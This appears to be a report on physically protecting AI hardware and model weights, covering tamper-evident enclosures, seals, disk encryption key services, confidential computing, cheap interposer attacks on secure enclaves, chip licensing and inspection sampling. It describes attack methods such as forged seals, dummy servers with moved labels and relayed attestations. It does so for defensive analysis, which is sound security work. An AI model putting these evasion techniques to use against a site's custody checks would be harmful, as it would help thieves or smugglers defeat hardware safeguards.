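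Another method monitors the space inside a case instead of its walls. A small transmitter fills the case with radio waves, and a receiver records how they reflect. Opening the lid or pushing a tool inside changes the reflections. Staat and colleagues described such an "anti-tamper radio" in 2021. It could protect a whole server without a mesh around each board.

The evidence for this method is still limited. According to Petrie and Aarne, the detection tests on that prototype used only metallic probes. Metal reflects radio waves strongly, so those tests don't establish how well the method would detect a plastic or glass tool. A working server also has turning fans and warming parts, and the receiver has to filter out the effects of both. Any result from a laboratory case without these disturbances needs repeating on a running AI server before a site relies on it.

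### Why an AI rack is harder to enclose

O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on hardware security concerns low-power devices such as smart cards. They report that existing protections have had little testing on the kinds of chips used to train AI models, and that adapting enclosures may take substantial work.

Heat is the most obvious difficulty. A cover that completely surrounds a chip traps its heat, and an NVIDIA B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne describe two places to put the cover. It can fit between the chip and its cooling plate, where it has to be extremely thin and conduct heat well, or it can surround both, which requires some way to carry the heat out through the cover.

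For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. Radio sensing could detect changes to the foam. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through a similar barrier. Alternatively, the coolant inside could circulate in a closed loop and transfer its heat to a second loop at the boundary, so that no liquid crosses it. Petrie and Aarne don't report testing any of these proposals.

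The data cables need openings too. A modern network card can handle 800 gigabits a second, or 100 gigabytes:

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 100 gigabytes per second = 10 seconds

If a one-terabyte model crossed such a link unencrypted, someone tapping the cable outside the enclosure could copy it in about ten seconds. The accelerator therefore has to encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure, without slowing a job in which thousands of accelerators wait for one another's results. Thiergart and colleagues require this encryption on all links between accelerators in their Weight Enclaves.

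Repairs are probably a bigger problem than either. Ideally nobody would ever open a secure enclosure after closing it, but AI hardware fails often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators, which recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware issues. Even if all 466 were unexpected, that makes at most 363 hardware interruptions, or about 0.15 per accelerator per year. At that rate:

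| What one enclosure contains | Hardware interruptions per year |
|---|---|
| 1 accelerator | 0.15 |
| A compute tray with 4 | 0.6 |
| A rack with 72 | 11 |

Some of these faults would clear after a restart, and others would be in cables or switches outside the enclosure. Meta's accelerators were also an older model. But a sealed rack could plausibly need to be opened several times a year, and each opening gives a technician access to all 72 accelerators.

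One way around this is to build in spare accelerators, so that a rack keeps working after a few failures. Petrie and Aarne think this is easier in an NVL72, where every accelerator connects to central switches, than in Google's TPU systems, where each chip has a place in a grid and a single failure makes data harder to route. The owner would have to pay for accelerators that may never be used.

Small enclosures avoid most of the servicing problem, but there are far more of them to produce false alarms. Take a hall with 100 racks, or 7,200 accelerators, and give each accelerator its own enclosure. Suppose that each enclosure raises a false alarm once in a hundred years on average:

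7,200 ÷ 100 = 72 false alarms per year

At Meta's rate, the same hall might already have about 1,100 hardware interruptions a year, so 72 more would be a manageable nuisance. The cost of these false alarms depends on how the enclosure responds. If it erases a key, staff inspect the accelerator and load a new key. If it permanently destroys the accelerator, worth about $69,000 (an eighth of the $550,000 price of an eight-accelerator server), the hall loses about $5 million a year.

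### The enclosure proposed for AI accelerators

The most detailed public design work on such enclosures is part of a proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. ARIA, a British research agency, commissioned the series that includes Petrie and Aarne's study. FlexHEG is meant to let an AI developer prove what its accelerators have done, for example under an international treaty, without revealing its methods. A "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator's work, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering.

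The enclosure has to withstand the accelerator's owner, which reverses the usual roles in custody. The owner has unlimited time with the machine, employs the guards and writes the visitor log. Walls and two-person rules can't help much against someone who controls them, so protection depends mainly on the enclosure and outside inspectors.

Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for verification. To cheat secretly on a treaty at a useful scale, a developer or state would have to tamper with many accelerators, and inspectors would not need to notice every one. But if the guarantee is about the future, such as a promise never to train a model above a certain size, a state could break the treaty openly and ignore the inspectors, so the enclosure has to disable the accelerator by itself.

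The argument seems right for treaties, and it also explains why evidence of tampering isn't enough to protect weights. A spy needs only one compromised machine, and an inspector who finds the damage a week later can't bring the weights back. Petrie and Aarne distinguish these two cases in their threat models. They also note that an owner could tamper with a few accelerators and report them as lost. Any custodian inspecting seals therefore has to count the accelerators too, because the missing ones could be those that were tampered with.

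For disabling an accelerator, they describe three mechanisms:

- Capacitors could send a destructive voltage through the chip. A maker could probably add them to existing designs.
- Tiny one-way switches inside the chip could change permanently, so that it no longer works. Chip designers would have to include them from the start.
- A thin layer of reactive material could burn the chip's surface. They call this option more experimental.

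All three make false alarms expensive, and few operators are likely to accept them while a rule or treaty doesn't require it.

The enclosure could surround anything from a chip to an entire data centre. Larger ones are quicker to design because they don't have to fit a particular accelerator, especially if they match standard tray or rack dimensions. But they also give an attacker more surface to search for a flaw, and one breach gives access to many accelerators. Petrie and Aarne favour nesting enclosures, so that a larger outer one makes it harder to bring precise tools to the chip inside.

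They recommend starting with a project to adapt existing seals, locks and cameras into a tamper-evident enclosure that operators could fit to existing data centres within one to three years. They estimate two to ten person-years of work and want outside attackers to test the result. The project includes designing repair procedures that nobody can use as cover for tampering. They give stronger tamper resistance a lower priority because they expect companies to develop it commercially to protect model weights.

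By March 2026 that expectation hadn't been met, because the security models for commercial accelerators still excluded physical attacks. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, but lets each organisation choose the mechanism. It lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

The draft requires at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for the encryption devices that link separate sites, but gives no level for accelerators. It also instructs buyers to test a sample before accepting a delivery, but the features it lists for testing are memory isolation, attestation and the rejection of unsigned code. A buyer who has paid for tamper protection should also have a laboratory try to open a few units, accepting that they won't be usable afterwards.

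Anti-tamper radio may conflict with the SL5 draft, which bans wireless devices from Red Zones and requires staff to remove or disable wireless functions in all equipment. The draft also requires shielded rack enclosures for systems that process protected models, though a closed metal cabinet would otherwise be well suited to radio sensing. A site using the method would presumably need an exception.

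None of these designs is likely to stop the most capable attackers. Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per machine. That cost matters a great deal for a treaty, where a violator has to open thousands of accelerators, but hardly matters for weight theft, where an attacker with the largest budget RAND considers can spend millions on a single accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues add that the necessary tools, such as electron microscopes and the ion beams that can alter a finished chip, are getting cheaper.

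### Seals and the people who check them

A seal is the cheapest form of tamper evidence, and it works on a server lid or cabinet door as well as on a trailer. Seals are widely used despite their poor reputation. Much of the published testing comes from teams led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos and later Argonne, two US national laboratories. They reported that practised people could defeat most of the seals they examined quickly and with cheap tools, and that expensive seals didn't reliably do better. Many of the improvements they proposed were also cheap, and often concerned how people used and inspected a seal.

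Petrie and Aarne warn that some seals used in nuclear monitoring have reportedly been compromised, citing *Efficacy of Tamper-Indicating Devices* by Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco. They still want to use seals, combined with the cameras that most data centres already have, because they think defeating one seal is much easier than defeating seals on a large share of a site's accelerators without anyone noticing.

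A small calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose an inspector examines every seal in a hall but recognises a good forgery only one time in five. If an attacker has opened a single tray, the chance of discovery is 20 per cent. If the attacker has opened 20 trays:

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99

An inspector with a 20 per cent chance of spotting any one forged seal will almost certainly find at least one of 20, provided that each detection is independent of the others. If all 20 have the same flaw and the inspector doesn't know to look for it, the chance of finding any could stay close to 20 per cent. Using two types of seal, or two inspectors with different training, makes it less likely that all the forgeries will be missed for the same reason.

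How staff handle the seals matters at least as much as which seals they buy. As with freight seals, the inspector needs an independent record to check the seal against. Here, that record is a number and photograph that the technicians on the floor can't change. Someone other than the person who applied the seal should inspect it. Inspectors also need hands-on practice with damaged and forged seals, because a good forgery won't look broken.

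Staff should keep unused seals in a locked cabinet and count them separately. Anyone with access to both the spare seals and the seal record can open a server, fit a new seal, and change the record to match. Staff should also destroy used seals, because an attacker could reuse the parts.

Frequent repairs make this harder. In the hall with 1,800 compute trays, a technician with a valid fault ticket may cut several seals a day. If the technician also plants something, the new seal will be genuine and its number will be in the record. The seal shows only that nobody has opened the tray since the repair. A second person therefore has to watch the whole job and apply the new seal, and the record has to link its number to the ticket that justified cutting the old one.

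Two people could check every seal in that hall in a working day, since 1,800 seals at 30 seconds each take 15 hours. A site could do this every month, with extra checks after an alarm or an unexplained shutdown.

The owner also has to decide in advance how staff will respond when a seal fails inspection. Shutting down a tray may interrupt a job that uses thousands of accelerators, and the shift leader will be tempted to blame a clumsy technician and fit a new seal. A written rule makes that harder. It requires staff to take the tray out of service, send it unopened to an examiner, replace every key it could have held, and review the camera footage back to the last good inspection. If inspections are monthly, the site has to keep its recordings for at least a month.

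## Making a removed machine unreadable or unusable

A seal can show that somebody opened a machine, but it can't protect a machine that has already been stolen. After a theft, the owner is protected only if the thief can't read the data or run the hardware. Encryption products on sale today can keep the data safe if the owner has stored the key where the thief can't use it. Preventing the thief from running the hardware would require accelerators that stop working without permission, and for now those are mostly proposals.

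### Stored, moving and in use

Model weights can be stored on a drive, moving between chips, or in memory while accelerators compute with them. NVIDIA notes that companies could protect stored and moving data long before they could protect data in use. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) explains that accelerators still need readable weights because methods for computing on encrypted data aren't yet practical at the scale and speed of AI services.

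A server's memory loses its contents when a thief unplugs it, so the drives matter most in an ordinary theft. Readable memory and unencrypted links are a bigger worry when a dishonest technician can work on the server while it runs.

### Where the key is

Disk encryption makes everything on a drive unreadable to anyone without the key. It protects the data on a stolen drive only if the thief didn't also take the key.

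Many drives encrypt everything they store with a key of their own, which makes fast erasure possible. But unless somebody sets a password, such a drive decrypts its contents for anyone who plugs it in. A server can instead keep the key in the security chip on its mainboard, or fetch it over the site's network from a key service, a separate machine that stores keys and grants or refuses requests for them.

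| What the thief takes | Key in the drive, no password set | Key in the server's security chip | Key released by the site's key service |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drive | Readable | Unreadable | Unreadable |
| The whole server | Readable | The drives unlock when the server starts, which leaves only its login and other software protections | Unreadable, unless the key service accepts the stolen server |

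Suppose a thief takes a complete server with a model stored on its encrypted drives. If the server's security chip holds the decryption key, it releases the key whenever the server starts with its usual software. Operators like this arrangement because the server can restart without anyone typing a password, but it also means the drives unlock when the thief starts the server elsewhere. The thief still has to get past the login, with unlimited time and physical access to the hardware.

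If the site's key service holds the key to a server's encrypted data, the server has to request the key every time it starts by sending an attestation, a signed statement of its identity and software. A stolen server can't reach the service, so the thief can use the hardware but can't read the data.

This only works if a thief cannot reach the key service. Attestation identifies a machine and the software it runs but not its location, so a stolen server could still pass every check if the key service accepts requests over the internet. The key service should therefore respond only on the site's internal network, and the owner must remove a missing server from the service's list immediately. If nobody notices the loss until a yearly stocktake, the server could stay on the list for months.

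The key service also has to be somewhere burglars who take the servers won't find it, such as a locked room in another part of the building. A site needs at least two key services, because if the only one is down, servers that restart can't load their models. After a power cut, the key services have to start first, and somebody on shift has to know how to unlock them.

Giving each drive its own key makes a loss easier to deal with. In the hypothetical hall with 9,000 drives and keys of 32 bytes each:

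9,000 × 32 bytes = 288,000 bytes

Each of the 9,000 drives has its own key, and all the keys together take up less space than a photograph. When drive 4821 goes missing, the owner can delete its key, along with any backups, without affecting the other drives. A thief could store the encrypted copy and wait for a way to read it, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "harvest now, decrypt later". Deleting the key prevents the thief from getting it years later from a careless employee, but a new technique might still break the encryption.

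### What Anthropic and Pattern Labs ask of an inference system

Their paper describes how a model's owner can run it on another company's machines without letting that company read the weights. Pattern Labs is a security firm that has since renamed itself Irregular. The design relies on a trusted execution environment, or TEE, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's own operating system can't read its memory. The weights arrive encrypted, and then:

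1. The TEE sends the key service an attestation that includes a temporary public key.
2. The key service checks the signature and confirms that the TEE is running approved software.
3. The key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
4. The TEE, which alone can open that message, decrypts the weights inside its own boundary.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. Using the cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, but anyone who takes over the model owner's administrator account could make one small policy change to give themselves permission to decrypt. Running the key service on the model owner's machine avoids that, but the owner has to build it securely and protect its network connection. The third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so the key never leaves the TEE.

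RAND's two highest levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require the last option. They also require that someone audit and sign the code in the TEE, and that the TEE include protection against physical attacks. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a key service running in one has to stay on and hold the key in encrypted memory. This helps with custody because the key disappears if somebody unplugs the machine. But a long power cut could also destroy the key to a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, unless another protected machine holds a copy.

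One suggestion for the riskiest models is to keep the key service offline until somebody needs to load the weights. This makes sense for a model that loads once a month. But in a large hall where parts fail every day, replacement machines need the key so often that the service would hardly ever be offline.

They also insist on removing a retired TEE's permission to decrypt, especially if it had a security flaw. Otherwise an attacker could start the old, flawed version and use it to get the key. The same rule should apply to old servers, which should be taken off the key service's list before they go to a reseller.

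The paper covers only inference. It doesn't protect backups or the readable copy that exists when training ends, and it recommends destroying that copy once the encrypted one is in place. It also leaves out the links between accelerators, which manufacturers have since been working on.

### Encryption across the whole rack

Confidential computing began on general-purpose processors, and NVIDIA brought it to accelerators with the H100. An accelerator with built-in support receives encrypted data, decrypts it, keeps the readable version only in its own memory, and encrypts the results before sending them out. It also switches off debugging features that could reveal what is in memory.

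Thiergart and colleagues point out that the next generation, Blackwell, still relies on a TEE in the server's main processor for memory isolation and code checks, which the accelerator doesn't control itself. For SL5 they want an accelerator that can shut the host out by itself. It would have to block the host's access before decrypting anything, finish encrypting before restoring access, and store its keys where the host can't reach them. They cite a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, that doesn't require trusting the main processor.

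NVIDIA's Vera Rubin extends the protection from single accelerators to the whole rack. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale TEE, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among the 72 accelerators and 36 processors, which would protect against someone tapping a cable inside the rack. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. AMD's competing rack, Helios, puts more emphasis on open standards, according to VentureBeat.

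NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the Vera Rubin rack runs nearly as fast with encryption as without. NVIDIA's own test of Qwen 3.5 on Blackwell also found minimal overhead. If customers get similar results, slowdown is no longer a good reason to leave encryption off.

Outsiders have a hard time checking how well GPU confidential computing works. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced the earlier design together from scattered documents, because only one component, the accelerator's driver module, was open source, and it could offer only reasoned guesses about some parts. Attestations protect customers only if they are validated properly, and 84 per cent of respondents had difficulty validating them in a survey by an industry consortium and the research firm IDC, cited by VentureBeat.

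### Cheap attacks on encrypted memory

In 2025, two groups of university researchers published three attacks on the processors this protection depends on. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory modules.

| Attack | Researchers | Processors | Stated cost | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and University of Birmingham | Intel and AMD servers with the older DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
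| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Third-generation Intel Xeon, DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The key that signs Intel attestations |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and a private firm | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 and AMD Zen 5, with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD machine |

The cost figures come from KU Leuven, SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) in *TEE.fail*. They cover equipment but not expertise, so not everyone with $1,000 could repeat the work. Still, earlier research had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000. The budget is now within RAND's limit for amateur attackers and would be negligible for a state agency.

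The attacker also has to reach the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the server's operating system. An outside burglar is unlikely to have that control, but a cloud provider's employee might. KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff as possible attackers and warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace. A seal on the server's lid could still reveal that someone had opened it.

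All three attacks exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, for two of them, that identical data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted result until the key changes, so an observer can look for patterns. An older Intel design for personal computers avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up the stronger encryption so that the server version could protect a terabyte.

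Intel and AMD responded that these products aren't meant to stop physical attacks. Intel didn't plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM, but it recommended an integrity mode on newer Xeons that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept to the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD announced in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations.

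The manufacturers had published these limits beforehand, so they can fairly say they never promised more. But many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust whoever runs the building, and an exception for people with physical access removes much of the protection they thought they were paying for.

### What a forged attestation does to a key service

An interposer can't observe the weights on a stolen server that is switched off, because they are not in memory. The danger after a theft comes from the attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from one Intel machine and could then sign false attestations on any machine. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran an AI application with no protection while the checks still passed.

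Suppose a thief has an encrypted drive from a data centre and an ordinary server whose attestation key has been extracted. If the key service releases the weights' key to any genuine Intel machine with the right software, the thief could use the attestation key to obtain it, even though nobody tampered with a server at the site. If the service accepts only machines in the site's inventory, the thief needs the attestation key of one of those. A stolen server would provide it, which is another reason to remove missing servers from the inventory quickly.

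Chuang and colleagues recommend such a list of approved processors, and report that several projects are adopting such lists or location checks. Intel likewise suggests that owners show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. *TEE Anchor*, from September 2026, proposes that an organisation vouch for its machines. All of these methods depend on somebody guarding the listed machines, so encryption meant to replace trust in the site still depends on the site's custody of them.

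The underlying weakness remains. Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption in existing processors, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic as of 2026. Guards alone aren't enough either. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described how researchers used only software to extract the root secret behind attestation on EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor.

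Vera Rubin racks use NVIDIA's own processors, which none of the three 2025 attacks targeted. This doesn't show that the processors would resist such attacks. Until someone independent has tried to attack them, a laboratory that wants to meet RAND's SL4 has to provide the required physical protection itself, with a locked cage, an escort who watches the technician's hands, and possibly a tamper-responding cover.

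### What a stolen accelerator needs to run

A thief can still sell a stolen machine even if its encryption is perfect. What the buyer needs to run it depends on how much of it the thief took.

| Stolen item | What the buyer must already have |
|---|---|
| Accelerator on a standard plug-in card | An ordinary server with a free slot, enough power and strong airflow |
| Accelerator board from a GB300 tray | A matching tray with its liquid cooling |
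| GB300 compute tray | 50-volt power and coolant connections, plus the rack's switches if it is to work with other trays at full speed |
| Complete GB300 rack | At least 135 kilowatts of power, liquid cooling, and a floor that can carry well over a tonne |

Software rarely prevents someone from using a removed machine. The basic firmware is already on the board, and anyone can download NVIDIA's drivers without proof of purchase. The manufacturer can refuse repairs and warranty claims for serial numbers that the owner has reported stolen, but this does little to deter people who buy from smugglers, since they don't expect a warranty.

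Trays and boards need matching equipment, which shrinks the market for them but doesn't eliminate it. Anyone who already runs GB300 racks will eventually need a spare, and buyers excluded by export rules can't order one from the manufacturer. Even if a tray no longer works, a dealer can sell its network cards, memory and drives separately.

Memory modules are even easier to sell because they fit servers from many manufacturers, which is presumably why the Salt Lake City thieves took them. Locking accelerators would not prevent thefts like that.

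Some processors already have a partial lock. AMD's Platform Secure Boot lets a server maker permanently tie a processor to its own firmware, so a processor from one brand of server won't start in another brand's. It was designed to block altered firmware rather than prevent theft, and a thief can get around it by selling to someone with the same brand of server. It also makes legitimate resale harder, since a second-hand processor may not work in the buyer's machine.

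### Licences that run out

A stronger lock would tie an accelerator to permission that its holder has to keep renewing. O'Gara and colleagues describe such a scheme, which they call offline licensing. It has three parts:

- A licence is a small digital file that allows one particular chip to do a fixed amount of work.
- A meter inside the chip counts the work.
- A throttle slows the chip or stops it when the allowance runs out.

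The meter could count elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved. Petrie, whose 2024 design O'Gara and colleagues summarise, prefers clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are easy to count and fairly hard to fake. Take a chip that runs at two billion cycles a second, and a licence meant to last 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

2,000,000,000 × 2,592,000 = 5,184,000,000,000,000 cycles

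After about 5.2 quadrillion cycles, the chip needs a new licence. A smuggled chip in storage uses none of this allowance, because the count advances only while the chip runs. A licence that expired on a calendar date would run out even in storage, but the chip would then need a clock that nobody could set back.

The design guards against the obvious forms of cheating. The issuer signs every licence with a private key, and the chip checks the signature, so the holder can't write their own. Licences are numbered, and the chip refuses any licence with a lower number than the last one it used, so the holder can't reuse an older one. Each licence also names a single chip, so a copy won't work on another chip.

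The holder could still attack the chip itself by tampering with the meter, the throttle or the memory that stores the issuer's public key. A lock that a skilled workshop can remove for $5,000 per chip would still deter people who steal a few accelerators, but perhaps not a smuggling network that handles thousands. O'Gara and colleagues consider research on licensing for AI hardware to be just beginning. Licensing would use familiar techniques, though. Computers already refuse to start with unsigned firmware, and Intel has sold server processors with features that stay locked until the customer buys a licence.

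The best argument for licensing is that it covers cases guards can't. If accelerators shipped without a licence, a hijacked truckload would be worth little more than its memory and metal. If an owner resold accelerators to a prohibited buyer, the issuer could refuse to renew the licences, and the owner couldn't supply renewals itself. O'Gara and colleagues add that remote shutdown combined with location checks might let governments allow chip sales to countries they would otherwise block.

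### NVIDIA's objection and the risk of stopping everything

NVIDIA rejected the idea in August 2025. In a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's GPUs don't have kill switches and shouldn't have them. He argued that a built-in way to disable a chip would create a weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip designed so that the US government would hold a spare key. Researchers found flaws in it. He also rejected the comparison with remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls that feature and can choose not to use it.

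NVIDIA has a commercial interest here. Chinese regulators had summoned it days earlier over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, and foreign customers are unlikely to buy accelerators that the US government could turn off. The argument still deserves an answer, because a flaw in a mechanism present in every accelerator would affect every data centre at once.

A licence is somewhat safer than a kill switch in this respect. Anyone who learns how to send a kill switch's command can stop the chip immediately. A licensed chip runs until its allowance is used up, so an attacker who wanted to shut down a data centre would have to block renewals until then. A thief who stole the issuer's signing key could write unlimited licences, which would defeat the scheme but wouldn't stop any chips.

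How long a licence needs to last depends on how early the site renews it. If a licence lasts 30 days and the site renews it when ten remain, the accelerators can keep running through a ten-day outage. A thief who takes one also gets that reserve, and so has between ten and 30 days of use. Daily licences would give a thief at most a day of use, but a hall with 7,200 accelerators would need 7,200 renewals a day, and a large training job could halt if one renewal failed.

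Deliberate abuse by the licence issuer is harder to prevent through technical design. The issuer could raise prices, favour some customers, or cut off a foreign hospital in a trade dispute. It could do harm just by delaying a renewal. How serious this risk is depends on who issues the licences.

| Issuer | Theft from the owner | Diversion by the owner | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | Covered | Not covered | The owner loses the signing key and can't run its own machines |
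| The manufacturer | Covered, once the owner reports the theft | Covered, if the manufacturer finds out | Commercial pressure, and one very attractive target for attackers |
| A government | Covered, once it learns of the theft | Covered, if it finds out | Political use against customers or other countries |
| Several parties together | Covered, once they learn of the theft | Covered, if they find out | Disputes or outages that hold up renewals |

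O'Gara and colleagues raise the last arrangement as a possible basis for international agreements. Its details matter a good deal. Suppose there are three issuers, each of them out of action 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If all three have to sign every licence, renewals fail about 3 per cent of the time, and any one of them can hold the customer to ransom. If any two are enough:

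3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Renewals then fail only 0.03 per cent of the time, and no issuer can block or grant a licence alone. Any two could still do either together, so a country that distrusts all three has no reason to accept the scheme.

For theft alone, a much simpler measure might be enough. The manufacturer could ship each accelerator locked, and the buyer could unlock it permanently once the receiving staff had checked the seals and serial numbers. Nobody would have any power over the chip afterwards, which answers most of Reber's objections, and thieves would have little reason to steal a shipment of locked accelerators. But an unlocked accelerator would still work for whoever had it, even if it was stolen from its rack a year later or its owner secretly sold it abroad.

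## Proving that the hardware is still on site

An owner who secretly sells accelerators abroad still has to satisfy the inspectors who come to count them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) describes how somebody might do that. Prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025 and allegedly posed as their final user. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone.

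The manufacturer's staff audited the company in August 2025. According to the indictment, the real servers were already gone, and the conspirators had filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, after using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them.

One of the three, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The charges against the other two remain allegations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, denies them. Ruei-Tsang Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors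 announced the case. Supermicro, widely believed to be the manufacturer, is not a defendant.

If the allegations are right, an auditor could have exposed the scheme by switching on a single server in that warehouse, but would have found nothing wrong by reading every label.

### Four methods and their blind spots

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counting labels | An object with the right label is in the right place | Dummies, moved labels, and parts taken from inside a casing |
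| Checking cryptographic device identities | The genuine chip is switched on and reachable | Spares in a storeroom, parts with no such identity, and a genuine chip that replies from somewhere else |
| Watching every entrance | Nothing left unrecorded while somebody was watching | Anything that left earlier, small items if nobody searches people, and removals that the guards themselves allow |
| Measuring location by signal delay | The chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Short moves, machines that are switched off, and a stolen key that replies in the chip's place |

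How much these gaps matter depends on who is checking. An owner looking for a thief can usually trust the site's own guards, network and labels, since a thief is unlikely to control all of them, but a government inspector who suspects the owner can't trust any of them.

None of the methods can find an accelerator that the owner never declared. To find one, an inspector needs the manufacturer's delivery records or a witness willing to report the undeclared machines.

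### How many machines to check

Testing a machine properly takes time, so inspectors will often test a random sample. The size of that sample depends on how many missing machines would be serious. Suppose a hall should contain N machines, d of them are missing or replaced by dummies, and the inspector checks n. Any particular missing machine escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, and all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)ᵈ. If the inspector accepts a chance b of missing them all, then:

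n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))

For 1,000 machines, ten of them missing, and a 5 per cent chance of overlooking all ten:

1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) = 1,000 × (1 − 0.741) ≈ 259

The formula is slightly cautious (the exact answer is 258). The required sample changes a great deal with the number missing:

| Missing machines out of 1,000 | Machines to check for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
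| 1 | 950 |
| 2 | 777 |
| 5 | 451 |
| 10 | 259 |
| 50 | 59 |
| 100 | 30 |

To have a 95% chance of detecting one stolen tray among 1,000, an owner has to check 950 and might as well check them all. An export inspector who suspects that a tenth of a shipment is missing needs to check only 30. The number of checks depends much more on the share missing than on the total. If 1% of the machines are missing, the inspector needs to check 259 out of 1,000 or 296 out of 10,000.

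This calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every dummy on sight. If the inspector recognises only half, the sample has to double, from 259 to about 518. An inspector who can't recognise a dummy at all will learn nothing from a sample of any size, and that is roughly what prosecutors say happened in the warehouse.

The inspector also has to choose the sample from the full inventory and give the owner no time to replace missing machines. With a week's notice, a dishonest owner could borrow machines from another site. An owner with two sites could show the same machines at both, unless inspectors visit both on the same day or compare the machines' identities.

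Small samples can still be useful if they are frequent. An inspector who checks a random 100 of 1,000 machines every month has only a 10 per cent chance of finding a single missing one on each visit. Over a year this adds up:

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

That might be enough to deter an owner from reselling a server, though it wouldn't protect readable model weights on it.

### Checking a device's identity

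A cryptographic identity is harder to move to another device than a sticker is. The manufacturer puts a private key inside the accelerator and publishes or holds the matching certificate. An inspector sends the accelerator a fresh random number, the accelerator signs it, and the inspector checks the signature against the certificate. A recording of an earlier response won't pass, because the number is different every time. A dummy with no working chip can't produce a signature.

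Software can check every running accelerator in a hall this way within minutes. A key service uses the same kind of attestation before it unlocks a model's weights, and the same weakness applies when attestation is used to prove presence. The server in front of the inspector could pass the question over the network to the real accelerator in another country and return its signature. TEE.fail demonstrated a similar relay with an NVIDIA attestation.

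The inspector should therefore disconnect the sampled machines from the outside network and run the test from their own laptop. At ten minutes per machine, 259 machines take 43 hours, or about three working days for two people. The machines can't do other work during the test, so most owners will want to limit testing. A sensible compromise is to check all the identities over the network every day, and to disconnect and test a random sample on each visit.

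Spares need a separate check, because an accelerator in a storeroom box can't sign anything. Staff can put a few on a test bench each month. Drives usually report a serial number without proving it, so the site still has to track them with labels, counts and exit searches.

A check can fail because an accelerator has broken, even if nothing has been removed. At the failure rate Meta reported, a hall with 7,200 accelerators would have about three hardware interruptions a day, some of which would leave an accelerator unresponsive. Someone has to inspect each unresponsive accelerator in person, preferably before the end of the shift, or a thief could pass off a removal as a breakdown.

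### Watching every entrance

An inspector can use an exit record to learn what has happened between visits. The inspector counts everything once, then adds what enters and subtracts what leaves. If the total differs from the next count, something passed the gate unrecorded or the first count was wrong.

Arms control has used this method for decades. Under the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, US inspectors kept a permanent watch at the gate, or monitored portal, of a missile plant in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors did not have to search either plant in full, and both could keep making missiles that the treaty allowed.

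Moving a missile takes a very large vehicle, so the inspectors could ignore people on foot. At a data centre, one person can carry a board or drive out through the gate, and several broken parts have to leave each day. Stopping only trucks would work well against the diversion of a few thousand accelerators but would be nearly useless against the theft of one drive.

### What signal delay can show

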